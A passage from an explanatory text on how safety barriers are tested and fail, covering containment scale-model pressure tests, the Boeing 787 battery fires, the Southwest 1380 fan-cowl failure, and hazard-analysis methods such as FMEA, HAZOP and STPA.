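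The membrane was necessary to find the bursting pressure, but it also prevented the failure that had occurred first. A British test of a one-tenth-scale model of the Sizewell B containment had the same limitation. The model had an internal bladder instead of a steel liner, so the test could not show whether a liner would have torn before the test ended. It ended at 2.4 times the design pressure because the base slab bent badly.

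### What the analysts predicted

Ten organisations from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany predicted how the reinforced-concrete model would behave in its test. Clauss (1987) published their predictions in *Round-Robin Pretest Analyses of a 1:6-Scale Reinforced Concrete Containment Model* before the result was known. Each team received the same construction drawings and measured properties for most of the materials, then worked independently, using its own methods. Some mainly calculated how the whole building would swell. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, also made separate computer models of the hatches and smaller openings.

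The teams predicted the failure pressure respectably for a structure that none of them had seen fail. Their predictions ran from about 130 to 190 psi, and the model failed at 145, so the lowest was about 10 per cent too low and the highest about 30 per cent too high.

The teams were less accurate about where and how failure would occur. Their predictions included leakage past a hatch, tearing of the liner, and shearing of the wall at its base. In the test, the main leak came from a 22-inch tear in the liner, along a row of the studs that anchor it to the concrete, where the thin sheet met a thicker plate. Many of the analysts had not recognised this mechanism. Some had listed several places where the liner might tear, with a range of pressures for each, and came reasonably close. Sandia noted that they had relied heavily on judgement as well as calculation.

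Walter von Riesemann, a leader of the programme, later explained that the liner had received so little attention because analysts had "a false sense of security" that the studs would break before the liner tore, and had expected the liner to stretch enough to survive. They had also underestimated the strength of the joint between wall and base, so they had expected the liner to tear there.

Pressure was easier to predict because it depends mainly on the total strength of the steel around the cylinder. Once that steel yields, a small rise in pressure stretches the whole wall a long way, and many weak details approach their limits together. An analyst can choose the wrong detail and still predict roughly the right pressure, so agreement on pressure is weak evidence that the analyst has understood how the building will fail.

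Analysts predicted that the hatch opening of the 1984 steel model would become oval and leak past its seals at 210 psi. The vessel failed near the hatch at 195 psi, so their pressure estimate was only 8 per cent too high, and they were nearly right about the location. But the vessel exploded instead of leaking. In a real accident, that difference could determine whether people nearby had time to leave.

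Predictions for the 1996 steel model varied much more. Seven organisations predicted failure at pressures from about 5 to 15 times the design value, and some expected the top of the vessel to buckle. The lowest predictions were close to the result, but they did not appear to be based on the mechanisms that caused the failure. Examination under a microscope suggested that the model may have failed because the heat of welding had softened the high-strength steel beside the hatch.

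Seventeen organisations predicted that the prestressed model would fail at about 2 to 5 times its design pressure. Roughly half expected bars or tendons to break, and roughly half expected leakage. Sandia and its contractor ANATECH jointly predicted the wall's strength well. They expected the tendons to fail at about 3.5 times the design pressure, and the wall burst at 3.6 times. They also correctly predicted that the liner would tear near the equipment hatch, but they expected this at 3.2 times the design pressure and it happened at 2.5. The wall had stretched by only about 0.2 per cent when the liner tore, before general yielding could make all the weak details fail together.

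Their prediction was also partly right for the wrong reason. It depended on high strain right beside the hatch collar, but the instruments there recorded much less than expected. Later analysis traced a likely tear to a small gap in the liner's anchorage, where the builders had interrupted a steel strip to pass a weld. Analysts could usually reproduce a failure once they knew where it had happened, but an authority approving an untested building doesn't have that information.

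### What changes with size

A scale model can reveal something about a full-size building because pressure produces the same stress in both. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the wall is

*σ = pR/t*

where *p* is the pressure, *R* the radius and *t* the wall thickness. If a builder uses the same steel and shrinks *R* and *t* by the same factor, the stress at a given pressure doesn't change, and the model should yield at the same pressure as the original. In the 1996 model the radius was one-tenth of full size but the wall was one-quarter, to make welding practical. The ratio *R/t* was therefore 2.5 times smaller than in the real plant, and the researchers had to multiply the plant's design pressure of 45 psi by 2.5. That is why the table gives 113.

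A quarter-scale model loses gas four times as fast, as a percentage per day, as a full-size building with a proportionally larger tear. This is because the area of the tear grows with the square of the size, while the volume of gas inside grows with the cube. The prestressed model leaked 1.63 per cent a day when the researchers first judged that its liner had torn. By this arithmetic, a full-size building would have lost about 0.4 per cent a day, which is within the limit of many American plants. The estimate is rough, because gas must also pass through cracks in the concrete, and the leak grew quickly at higher pressures.

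A quarter-scale wall also has only a quarter of the stress from its own weight that a full-size wall of the same concrete has. The researchers compensated for this in the prestressed model by tightening the vertical tendons more.

Welds and small fittings were the hardest parts to scale down. A builder can't shrink every weld, bolt and construction tolerance in proportion, and the zone that welding heat softens doesn't shrink in proportion to the plate either. Sandia acknowledged that such compromises often remove failure modes from a model. The 1996 vessel, for instance, had its hatch welded shut, so it could not leak past the hatch seals.

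A tear in a model may therefore be an artifact of the model. Sandia checked this for the liner in the reinforced-concrete model by pulling on separate specimens of liner, studs and concrete. The liner tore in the same relative place as in the model, but only after stretching much further, perhaps because nothing held the specimens at the sides. The Electric Power Research Institute paid for tests on nine full-scale sections of wall in Skokie, Illinois, which confirmed that strain in the liner concentrates around openings. The evidence that real liners have this weakness is fairly strong, but the evidence about which opening would fail first in a particular plant is much weaker.

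Blejwas and colleagues had called for several tests at several scales to show that the results were repeatable, but the large models were too expensive to duplicate. The closest thing to a repeat was a pair of tests on plain steel shells at 1:32 scale. One shell burst at about 135 psi after stretching by 20 per cent. The other, whose wall was about a tenth thinner, tore at about 110 psi after stretching by only 6 per cent. If simple shells can differ that much, a single test of a complicated building is an uncertain guide to how another will behave.

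The models were also new. For the prestressed one, the researchers set the tendon forces at the level they expected after 40 years of service, but they did not reproduce corrosion. By 2006, inspectors had found corrosion in more than a third of the operating American containments. Sandia studied its effect on the steel shells and liners, mainly by computer, and found that lost metal weakened a building where the stress was high but had little effect elsewhere. Real corrosion may occur in those high-stress areas.

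### What slow, cold pressure leaves out

Sandia left out the heat of a severe accident because including it would have raised the cost and put the instruments at risk, and because no single combination of heat and pressure represents every accident. The researchers planned to check their computer codes against the cold tests and then add heat in the calculations.

Eleven teams later did this for the prestressed model. Most found that heat changed the failure pressure by less than 10 per cent, but they disagreed on whether heat raised or lowered it. Heat also appeared to make failure at the openings more likely. No one heated and burst a similar model to check.

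Extreme heat can determine whether steel and seals hold, though moderate heat may matter little to a thick concrete wall. The experts who advised the NRC's 1990 accident study expected the Mark I at Peach Bottom to fail between 120 and 174 psi under pressure alone. With the drywell at 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit, their range fell to between 6 and 67 psi, so the containment might fail well below its design pressure of 56 psi. Tests of individual parts also showed seals giving way. A full-size airlock from a cancelled plant held 300 psi at 400 degrees Fahrenheit, but at 650 degrees its inner door leaked at 10 psi, though the outer door held.

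The tests also omitted sudden loads. Sandia argued that pressure in a severe accident usually builds over tens of seconds or minutes, which is slow for a structure. This is reasonable for steam and gradually burning hydrogen, but not for a detonation, which is over in a fraction of a second. Japanese researchers did shake one-tenth-scale models of concrete containments until they failed, but the models had already been through many smaller shocks, and analysts struggled to separate the effects of that accumulated damage.

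The models also left out the pipes that run through a real containment's wall to neighbouring buildings, and the buildings themselves. If the wall moves outwards by several inches and a pipe can't follow, the pipe or its seal may break while the wall is still sound. Sandia warned that this could be critical.

### How far the margins can be trusted

In the foreword to Sandia's overview, the NRC's research office wrote that the results "clearly demonstrate" margins of roughly two to five times the design pressure. The overview itself was more cautious, concluding that the measured strengths were at best an upper limit for real buildings. It explained that the tests were meant to check methods of calculation, not to establish a general margin, and that real containments have more openings and irregularities than the models.

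The authors' caution is better founded, because the models often failed at small details. Under steady pressure, though, all the large models held at least twice their design pressure before they leaked seriously, so a sound building of a similar type would probably survive an accident in which the pressure was moderately higher than calculated.

That margin doesn't apply to the pool forces in the Mark I. A torus might hold several times its design pressure and still have supports too weak for the upward push of the water. Even a test that burst the torus with slowly pumped gas would not have revealed the problem, because the water would not have moved.

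## How did two certified aircraft containments fail in service?

None of the American Mark I plants suffered the pipe break that would have produced those forces, so their owners had time to strengthen the supports. Two barriers on Boeing aircraft failed in service before anyone had strengthened them. In January 2013 the batteries of two Boeing 787s overheated and released smoke and flammable liquid, although Boeing had concluded that such a failure would stay within one cell. In April 2018 a fan blade broke off inside an engine of a Boeing 737. The blade did not pierce the ring around the fan, but pieces of the engine's outer covering flew off and hit the cabin, and a passenger died.

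### Thermal runaway in the 787 battery

The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery provides backup power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines are off. Each battery has eight cells in a metal box. A cell contains thin sheets of positive and negative material, rolled up with a plastic separator between them and soaked in a flammable liquid.

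If the separator fails, the positive and negative sheets touch and a large current flows inside the cell, which is called an internal short circuit. The current heats the cell, and if it gets hot enough, the materials inside react and give off more heat. These reactions speed up roughly exponentially as the temperature rises, while heat loss to the surroundings rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. Beyond a certain point, the cell produces heat faster than it can lose it and keeps getting hotter on its own, a process called thermal runaway. Pressure builds until a safety valve opens and the cell vents smoke and hot liquid.

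A cell in runaway can set off its neighbours by heating them until their separators melt too. The damage depends on how many cells fail, because eight cells hold eight times the energy of one. The original 787 relied on the spacing and insulation between cells to stop runaway from spreading, on the metal box to hold the battery together, and on the aircraft's ventilation to carry away smoke.

### The nail test and the plan that followed from it

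The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The FAA responded in September 2007 with nine special conditions. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The sixth dealt with the most heat the battery could generate in a short circuit, including one in a single cell. Thermal runaway was therefore a known failure mode that the FAA's requirements addressed.

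The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) notes that the FAA had already issued the same conditions in 2006 for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, which differed from the 787's in layout and capacity.

Boeing had decided how to deal with internal short circuits before the FAA issued its special conditions for the 787's battery. In November 2006 the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery. The nail connected the layers it pierced, imitating an internal short circuit. The cell grew hot and vented smoke, while the cells beside it warmed but did not vent.

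Boeing combined this result with service records for a similar GS Yuasa cell. It concluded that an internal short circuit would produce some heat in the affected cell and smoke that the ventilation could handle, but would not spread to other cells, damage the box or start a fire. Boeing's proposed certification plan therefore included no test that forced a cell into runaway to see whether the failure spread. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007.

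The nail test was a development test, which manufacturers run to guide their own design, and the FAA had not required it. It used a preproduction battery without its connections to the aircraft. Such tests are normal early in a design, but Boeing then used the result to decide which failure modes the formal tests would cover.

At an NTSB hearing in April 2013, Boeing and FAA witnesses said that at the time of certification they had believed only overcharging a cell or the battery could make temperature or pressure rise uncontrollably. They had also read the second special condition as covering only failures that produced both smoke and fire, which excluded a short-circuited cell that produced smoke but no fire.

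Some evidence supported their concern about overcharging. In another development test, GS Yuasa overcharged one cell until it vented, and a flame like a blowtorch burned through the battery box and a metal shield beside it. The safety assessment therefore attributed fire only to overcharging, which it treated as the result of several protective devices failing together. The French company Thales, which designed the power system that included the battery, drew up the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident. The tree had no branch for runaway spreading from one cell to the next.

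There was also evidence against the belief. The NTSB pointed out that lithium-ion batteries in mobile phones and computers were already short-circuiting internally, and that some overheated or exploded. Boeing had said in 2006 that its certification tests would show that the design made such failures impossible. A defect can grow inside a cell for months without outward signs, so even a charger or monitor that works perfectly may detect nothing until the short circuit happens.

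### January 2013 and the certified estimate

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw heavy smoke and two small flames at the auxiliary power unit's battery. The airline had received the aircraft 18 days earlier, and in 169 hours of flight its systems had recorded nothing unusual about that battery. Investigators concluded that one cell had short-circuited internally and that the other seven had then gone into thermal runaway.

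Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when the crew received a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu, and the 137 people on board evacuated on the emergency slides, four of them with minor injuries. Six of the eight cells in the main battery had vented. The FAA grounded the U.S. 787 fleet.

Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the entire 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the time both batteries had failed. That is a rate of at least one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. When a third cell vented in January 2014, the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, and the rate was still about 120 times the estimate.

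Three events are too few to fix the true rate precisely, but the gap is too large to be plausibly explained by bad luck. The estimate came from GS Yuasa's large industrial cells, which had a similar structure but not identical ingredients, and which had no failures that GS Yuasa knew of. Thales and GS Yuasa calculated a failure rate from this record using a standard statistical formula at 60 per cent confidence, then adjusted it for the size of the cell. The Japan Transport Safety Board called the calculation "probably inappropriate". Even correct statistics could describe only the industrial cells, so applying them to the aircraft cells meant assuming that the two would behave alike.

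### Why the failure spread in service

When a cell goes into runaway, its metal case swells. In the Takamatsu battery, the swollen case probably touched a metal bar that braced the cells inside the box. On the aircraft, a wire connects the box to the network that returns current to the battery. The contact therefore completed a circuit, and a very large current flowed through the box. As the case repeatedly touched the bar and moved away, electric arcs formed between them and heated the neighbouring cells further.

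GS Yuasa had not connected that ground wire in 2006. To see whether grounding mattered, the Japanese investigators repeated the nail test in November 2013 at a space agency laboratory in Kakuda. They ran two tests with the box grounded and one with it ungrounded.

In one grounded test, the current in the ground wire reached 1,630 amperes, the temperature inside the nailed cell reached about 950 degrees Celsius, and all eight cells vented within 46 minutes. In the other, a spark between the nail and the test frame ignited the gas within seconds, and four cells had vented when the investigators stopped the test. With the ground wire disconnected, only the nailed cell vented. The investigators concluded that the 2006 test had very likely ended mildly because the box was not grounded, and that Boeing should not have used it to exclude internal short circuits from the certification tests.

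American tests complicate this explanation. In March 2014, the NTSB had a laboratory drive a nail into a cell in a grounded battery at 11 to 14 degrees Celsius, about the temperature of the equipment bay in flight. The cell arced against the battery box and welded itself to it, but the ground wire melted through within 30 seconds, and no other cell vented. In a second test, the laboratory left the battery ungrounded and heated it to 70 degrees, its maximum intended operating temperature, and all the cells vented.

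Grounding was therefore not enough to spread the failure in the American test, and the failure spread through a hot battery without grounding. The Japanese and American tests are not directly comparable, because the Japanese ground wire differed from the aircraft's in length and material, and the American set-up included only one of the several electrical paths between the box and the airframe. Each arrangement was tested only once or twice, so chance differences between batteries may also have affected the results. But the Boston battery failed throughout at an ordinary bay temperature, so high temperature can't be the whole explanation either. The safest conclusion is that grounding and high temperature, both absent from the 2006 test, can each make the failure more likely to spread.

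### A box built for the worst result

Nobody established why the cells short-circuited, but several causes were possible. All the failures happened in January, and cold can make metallic lithium build up inside a cell. NTSB investigators also found that welding at GS Yuasa's factory could leave debris in the cells, and that the factory's inspections could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles in the windings.

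Boeing therefore had to plan for another short circuit. It changed the battery so that a failure was less likely to spread between cells, put it in a stainless-steel enclosure, and ran a duct from the enclosure to the outside of the aircraft. In April 2013 the FAA ordered these changes on every American 787 before it could fly passengers again. Boeing also ran two tests of an enclosure and duct with old-model batteries, heating a cell until it vented. In the first test, the next cell vented as well.

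On 14 January 2014, at Narita airport near Tokyo, a mechanic preparing a 787 for its next flight saw smoke flowing out of the aircraft. One cell in the main battery had vented inside the new enclosure, which sent the liquid overboard and kept it out of the cabin. The other seven cells still produced a normal voltage. This is good evidence that the enclosure can handle one failed cell, but it does not show how the enclosure would perform if all eight failed in flight.

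The test standard took longer to change. RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aircraft equipment, had published DO-311, a standard for lithium-ion batteries, in 2008. Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and the FAA all had people on the committee. DO-311 included a destructive test that triggered thermal runaway by overcharging, but it gave no specific procedure for simulating an internal short circuit. The FAA did not apply the standard to the 787 because the special conditions were already in force. After the two incidents, the NTSB urged the FAA to require tests that forced a cell into runaway and reproduced the battery's installation, temperature and use. In December 2017, RTCA published a revised standard, DO-311A, which includes tests of whether a battery can contain thermal runaway.

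### The fan-blade-out test

The second barrier is the fan case, the ring around the fan at the front of a jet engine. The CFM56-7B engine, which powers the Boeing 737-700, has an aluminium fan case and 24 titanium fan blades, each weighing nearly 11 pounds. If a blade breaks at its root, it flies outwards with enormous energy, and the case has to stop it from reaching the wing, the fuel or the cabin.

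Regulators require engine makers to demonstrate this on a real engine. Engineers run it at high speed and release a blade, usually with a small explosive charge. The case must stop debris from passing through its side. The engine must not catch fire or break from its mountings for at least 15 seconds, and it must be possible to shut it down. This test is much closer to the real event than the slow pressure test of a reactor building, because it produces the failure that the ring is meant to contain.

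An aircraft engine's housing, called the nacelle, includes an inlet and a fan cowl. The inlet, a large hollow ring bolted to the front of the fan case, guides air into the fan. The fan cowl, a pair of curved covers latched together, wraps around the case. CFM International, a partnership of General Electric and the French company Safran, made the engine, but the inlet and cowl were parts of Boeing's aircraft.

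The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on an earlier accident at Pensacola in 2016 describes CFM's tests of the engine. In a preliminary test in August 1995, the tip of the released blade travelled forward out of the case and went right through the inlet. Boeing then had a metal shield added to the inlet. In April 1996, CFM ran its first full engine test with the shielded inlet. CFM left off the cowl, as was usual in the industry, so that the engineers could watch the fan case.

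The case stopped the released blade, and the shield stopped its fragments. But five more blades slid forward out of their slots, and debris pierced both the case and the inlet. The impact also sheared the fasteners all the way around a joint at the back of the inlet. Boeing and the inlet's manufacturer decided that the inlet didn't need to be redesigned or tested further, because it had stayed attached and had withstood the first impact.

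CFM redesigned the part that held the blades in their slots and ran a second engine test in December 1996. This time CFM replaced the inlet with a bell-shaped duct of similar weight, stiffness and inner shape. The engine passed, but the test included neither the inlet nor the cowl that it would have in service.

### What happened on flight 1380

Southwest Airlines flight 1380 left New York for Dallas on 17 April 2018 with 144 passengers and five crew. At about 32,000 feet, a blade in the left engine broke at its root, where repeated loading had opened a crack. Specialists at the NTSB estimated that the crack had grown over about 20,000 flights. It was probably already there when mechanics overhauled the blade in 2012, but too small for their inspection method to find.

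The blade struck the bottom of the fan case. Some of its fragments went forward into the inlet, and the impact sent a bending wave through the case. Together, the fragments and the wave broke up part of the inlet.

A fitting at the bottom of the cowl connected it to a bracket on the fan case to help the cowl keep its shape. The blade had struck close to this fitting, and the force passed through it into the cowl, which cracked in both directions until all three latch assemblies failed. Large parts of the cowl came off, and one of them, part of a latch, hit the fuselage beside row 14 and knocked out a window. The cabin lost pressure at once. One passenger died and eight had minor injuries. The crew landed in Philadelphia about 17 minutes after the engine failed.

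The NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019) compares the accident with CFM's certification tests:

| | Certification tests | Flight 1380 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the blade | Released at twelve o'clock (the top) | Struck the case at six o'clock (the bottom) |
| Path of fragments going forward | Shallower angle | Steeper angle |
| Inlet | Damaged but still attached in the first test; absent from the second | More damage than in the tests; parts came off |
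| Fan cowl | Absent | Large parts of both halves came off |

The position mattered because the cowl was not equally strong all round. Boeing calculated after the accident that a blade was more likely to break the cowl if it struck near the bottom, because the fitting joined the cowl to the fan case there. The top may have been as good a place as any to release a blade when testing the fan case alone. CFM tested the engine without a cowl, so it could not have discovered the difference even if it had released the blade at the bottom.

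The Pensacola accident, 20 months earlier, had been a partial warning. A blade broke in an engine of the same type on another Southwest 737, most of the inlet tore off, and a piece of the inlet punched a hole 16 inches long in the fuselage. Nobody was hurt. Boeing's model had allowed for damage around as much as 100 degrees of the inlet's inner skin. At Pensacola, investigators could attribute damage around at least 112.5 degrees, and perhaps 210, to blade fragments. Nearly the whole blade had probably gone forward, but only the tip and middle had done so in the tests.

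After Pensacola, CFM introduced more sensitive inspections for cracked blades. By August 2019, inspectors had found 15 more cracked blades. The inspections made a broken blade less likely, but they did not make the nacelle better able to withstand one. The blade on flight 1380 had not yet come up for the new inspections.

The NTSB concluded that, given CFM's tests and Boeing's subsequent analyses, nobody could have predicted what happened after the blade broke on either flight. That seems fair for the route through the cowl fitting, which appears to have been an unknown failure mode. It is less convincing for the wider danger by 2018, because the Pensacola accident had already shown that a broken blade could send pieces of the nacelle into the cabin wall.

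### Why the test left out the production inlet

American rules cover the engine and the rest of the aircraft separately. The engine maker runs the fan-blade-out test to satisfy the engine rules, and the aircraft maker has to show that the aircraft is safe with that engine attached. CFM gave Boeing its test results, and the two companies worked out the forces that a lost blade would exert. Boeing used those forces to calculate how the inlet would respond, and concluded that no part of it should come off and endanger the aircraft.

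This division has practical advantages. An engine maker may sell the same engine for several aircraft, and it can finish its tests before the final inlet exists. Since each full test destroys an engine, CFM could not have repeated it for every combination of blade position and nacelle.

At an NTSB hearing on the accident, Victor Wicklund of the FAA testified that the rules did not require a production inlet in the certification test. According to AVweb's *NTSB Holds Hearing On Southwest 1380 Accident*, he added that if a test had included one and produced the damage seen on flight 1380, it would most likely have counted as a failure. An engine could therefore pass without a production inlet even if it would probably have failed with one.

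Boeing's analysis of the cowl was supposed to fill the gap. It used the best modelling tools of the 1990s but did not account for the force that passed through the fitting, and the calculated stresses were too low. Neither American nor European rules required manufacturers to look for the impact positions most dangerous to the nacelle.

### The same pattern on the Boeing 777

Two older Boeing 777s operated by United Airlines lost engine coverings in a similar way. On flight 1175 to Honolulu, in February 2018, a blade broke in a Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engine, and the inlet and cowls broke apart. Two earlier inspections had found signs of a defect where the blade was cracking. The aircraft landed safely.

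Flight 328 lost a whole blade on 20 February 2021, about five minutes after leaving Denver. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the flight lists parts of the inlet, fan cowls and thrust reverser among the pieces that came off. None of the 239 people on board was hurt.

The inlet material partly accounted for the difference between test and service in these engines. Pratt & Whitney had tested the engine with an aluminium inlet, but the inlets on the two United aircraft had parts made of carbon-fibre composite. Aluminium can stretch permanently as it absorbs energy and so pass load to other parts without breaking, which the composite could not do in the same way. On flight 1175, the NTSB (2021) found that the composite bulkhead at the back of the inlet was less capable than the aluminium one used in the certification test. Computer simulations for flight 328 pointed to the same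 weakness.

Aviation Week's *How Regulators, OEMs Are Addressing Aircraft Nacelle Safety* observes that in both United incidents and on flight 1380 the engine met its requirements for containing a lost blade, because no fragments escaped through the ring. Engineers call such a failure "contained" even if the housing around the ring falls apart. The label is correct under the engine rules but is a poor guide to the danger to people in the cabin.

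### Repairs and rules

The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing find the most dangerous impact positions on the 737's fan case and redesign the cowl to survive impacts there. It wanted the new cowl on both new aircraft and those already in service. FlightGlobal's *Boeing commits to NTSB's recommended CFM56 fan cowl* reported that Boeing agreed to the change. In December 2023 the FAA proposed requiring airlines to modify the engine housings by the end of July 2028, more than ten years after the accident. Under that deadline, some 737s could still be flying with the original parts in 2026 and would depend on inspectors to find a cracked blade before it broke.

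The FAA told FlightGlobal that it had issued three orders for the 777s in March 2022, requiring stronger engine cowlings and better blade inspections.

The NTSB also recommended changing the certification rules, and asked the European regulator to do the same. Engine and aircraft makers would have to analyse together the impacts at every critical position, in all operating conditions, and design the nacelle to withstand them. Engineers could search for the worst positions with computer models, which have improved since the 1990s, instead of running a destructive test at each one. But the models would need to be checked against tests that included a realistic inlet and cowl. Otherwise the new rule would again depend on calculations that nobody had compared with a real failure.

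### A dismissed failure mode and a boundary drawn too narrowly

Engineers on the 787 had identified the failure mode and had a suitable way to test it. They ran the nail test at a moderate temperature on a battery without its ground wire, and because the result was mild, they left runaway out of the certification tests. They could have run a second nail test on a hot or properly connected battery, which might have given a different result, as later tests did.

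CFM's test showed that the 737 engine's fan case could stop a blade, and the case did so on Flight 1380. But the cowl broke, and the damage extended to a window in row 14. Repeating the test would not have revealed this danger, because CFM tested the engine without a cowl.

An authority would need a different check to find each mistake. To catch the battery error, it could have compared the test battery with the installed one and asked about every difference, including the missing wire, the missing charger and the temperature. The same comparison might have found the composite inlets on the 777s. It would have found less wrong with CFM's test, because the engine rules allowed parts to be left out. To find that mistake, someone had to trace how the force of the impact would travel beyond the ring and what it would break there.

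The two mistakes can also occur together. If CFM had fitted a cowl but still released the blade at the top, the cowl might well have survived, which would have increased confidence in a part that could still fail when struck from below.

The two failures also affected the certificates differently. The finding that CFM's fan case could contain a blade remained true after the passenger's death. Boeing wrongly found that the 787 battery would not spread a short circuit, and wrongly calculated that a lost blade would not tear dangerous pieces from the 737's nacelle.

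In both aircraft, the failure spread through a connection between two companies' products. GS Yuasa tested the battery by itself, but the ground wire was part of Boeing's aircraft. CFM tested the engine, but the fitting that carried the blow into the cowl was part of Boeing's nacelle. Each supplier could test its own product thoroughly and still miss the effect of the connection, so the authority has to make someone responsible for testing or analysing the two products together.

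## How do engineers look for failure modes nobody has seen?

Nobody seems to have foreseen that a blade hitting the bottom of a 737's fan case could break the cowl. To find a failure like that in advance, engineers work through a design with a fixed set of questions that make them consider events they would otherwise miss.

### Three searches of a laboratory cabinet

A technician might handle a toxic powder through gloves built into a sealed cabinet. A fan draws air out of the cabinet, through a filter that catches the powder, and back into the room. Fresh air enters through a small inlet. The fan keeps the pressure inside slightly below the room's, so air should leak in rather than out. A controller measures the pressure difference, adjusts the fan to keep it steady, and sounds an alarm if it becomes too small. To change the filter, a technician switches the controller to maintenance mode,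 which stops the fan and silences the alarm.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Would the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Motor stops | Powder can drift out through the inlet | Yes |
| Filter | Clogs | Fan speeds up until it can't keep up | Only at the end |
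| Filter | Tears | Fan blows powder into the room | No |
| Glove | Small hole | Powder may reach the technician's hand | Probably not |
| Pressure sensor | Sticks at a normal reading | Fan could stop without warning | No |

The torn filter is the most worrying failure because the pressure reading looks normal while powder blows into the laboratory. Air passes through the torn filter more easily, so the pressure inside drops and the controller slows the fan to compensate.

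Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The result can mislead, because a failure that scores 10, 2 and 5 gets the same priority as one that scores 2, 10 and 5, even though the first might kill someone and the second might be a weekly nuisance.

FMEA is weaker at finding failures in which no part has broken. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from flows instead of parts. A team takes one flow at a time and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as".

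For the cabinet's inlet, "reverse" means air flowing out. When the team asks what could cause that, someone may remember that a large extractor hood in the same room lowers the room's pressure when it starts, so powder could drift out until the controller compensates. For "more", the team might recall that technicians clean the cabinet with a compressed-air hose, which could bring in air faster than the fan removes it. For "as well as", they might think of steam from a hot dish, which could soak and weaken a paper filter. An FMEA could easily omit all three, because each begins with every part working.

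Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on commands. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for engineers who want to use it on real projects. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and works out how each could come about. It can be unsafe for a controller to give a command at the wrong time, fail to give it, or continue it for too long.

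Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft landing that fails even though every part works as designed. The spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold, the touchdown sensors register the vibration, and the computer switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

In the cabinet, the command "stop the fan" is safe during a filter change but unsafe when there is loose powder inside. Suppose a technician selects maintenance mode and then has to leave. A colleague arrives, hears no alarm, assumes the cabinet is running and opens a jar of powder. A HAZOP team would consider "no flow", but might look no further than a broken fan or a power cut. An analyst using STPA would be led to the colleague's mistaken assumption and to a cheap remedy, such as a light that shows when the fan has stopped. However, the same analyst might miss a door seal that hardens with age, which a team doing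 an FMEA would routinely include.

A good team could find any of these failures with any of the three methods, but could also miss the same failure with all of them. For example, powder leaves the laboratory if a technician throws a used filter into an ordinary bin, but the analysis will cover this only if someone has counted disposal as part of the system.

### When two teams search the same system

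In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, STPA and fault-tree analysis to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. The result is less informative about filters and seals than about software, and a wider range of requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

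In 2014, Henry Potts and colleagues compared two ways of finding risks at a British clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. Staff and software developers who knew the system well held two workshops on the same day. One used a hospital version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used a structured "what if" discussion and found 61. Each method found fewer than half of the risks the other found. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with the risks already known from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

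Some of that difference may have come from the people rather than the methods. In 2009 Nada Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital groups to carry out separate FMEAs of the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Each group listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 per cent were common to both. Engineering teams studying a containment from detailed drawings might agree more closely. Still, a second team is probably worth having, even if it uses the same method as the first.

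STPA's advocates claim that it finds everything the older methods find, and more. These studies don't establish that for a physical barrier.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers face a version of this problem with automatic braking and steering. The system may misclassify the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle even when its camera works perfectly. The international standard ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such hazards. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

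ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm that the car behaves safely | Change the design or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | No action possible yet | Search for these scenarios |

The developer first addresses the known hazards, for example by improving the camera or preventing the system from operating in fog. It then searches for unknown ones, using methods such as STPA, simulations with randomly varied conditions, and long drives on public roads. Suppose a test car fails to see a white lorry against a low sun. The scenario is now known, so engineers can fix the fault, test the fix, and look for similar cases. The search continues after the cars go on sale, because drivers meet conditions that the test fleet did not.

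Under the standard, the developer sets a target for the evidence it will collect before release and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. But nobody can directly measure the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown. A developer can count the scenarios it has found and perhaps estimate the rest statistically. A falling rate of discovery is encouraging only if the tests keep reaching new conditions, because another million kilometres on the same dry motorway would reveal little about driving in snow.

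### A list for ten thousand years

The U.S. Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a mine 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. The waste includes rags, tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The salt slowly flows under pressure and should eventually close around the waste. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified that the site met the agency's 10,000-year disposal standards.

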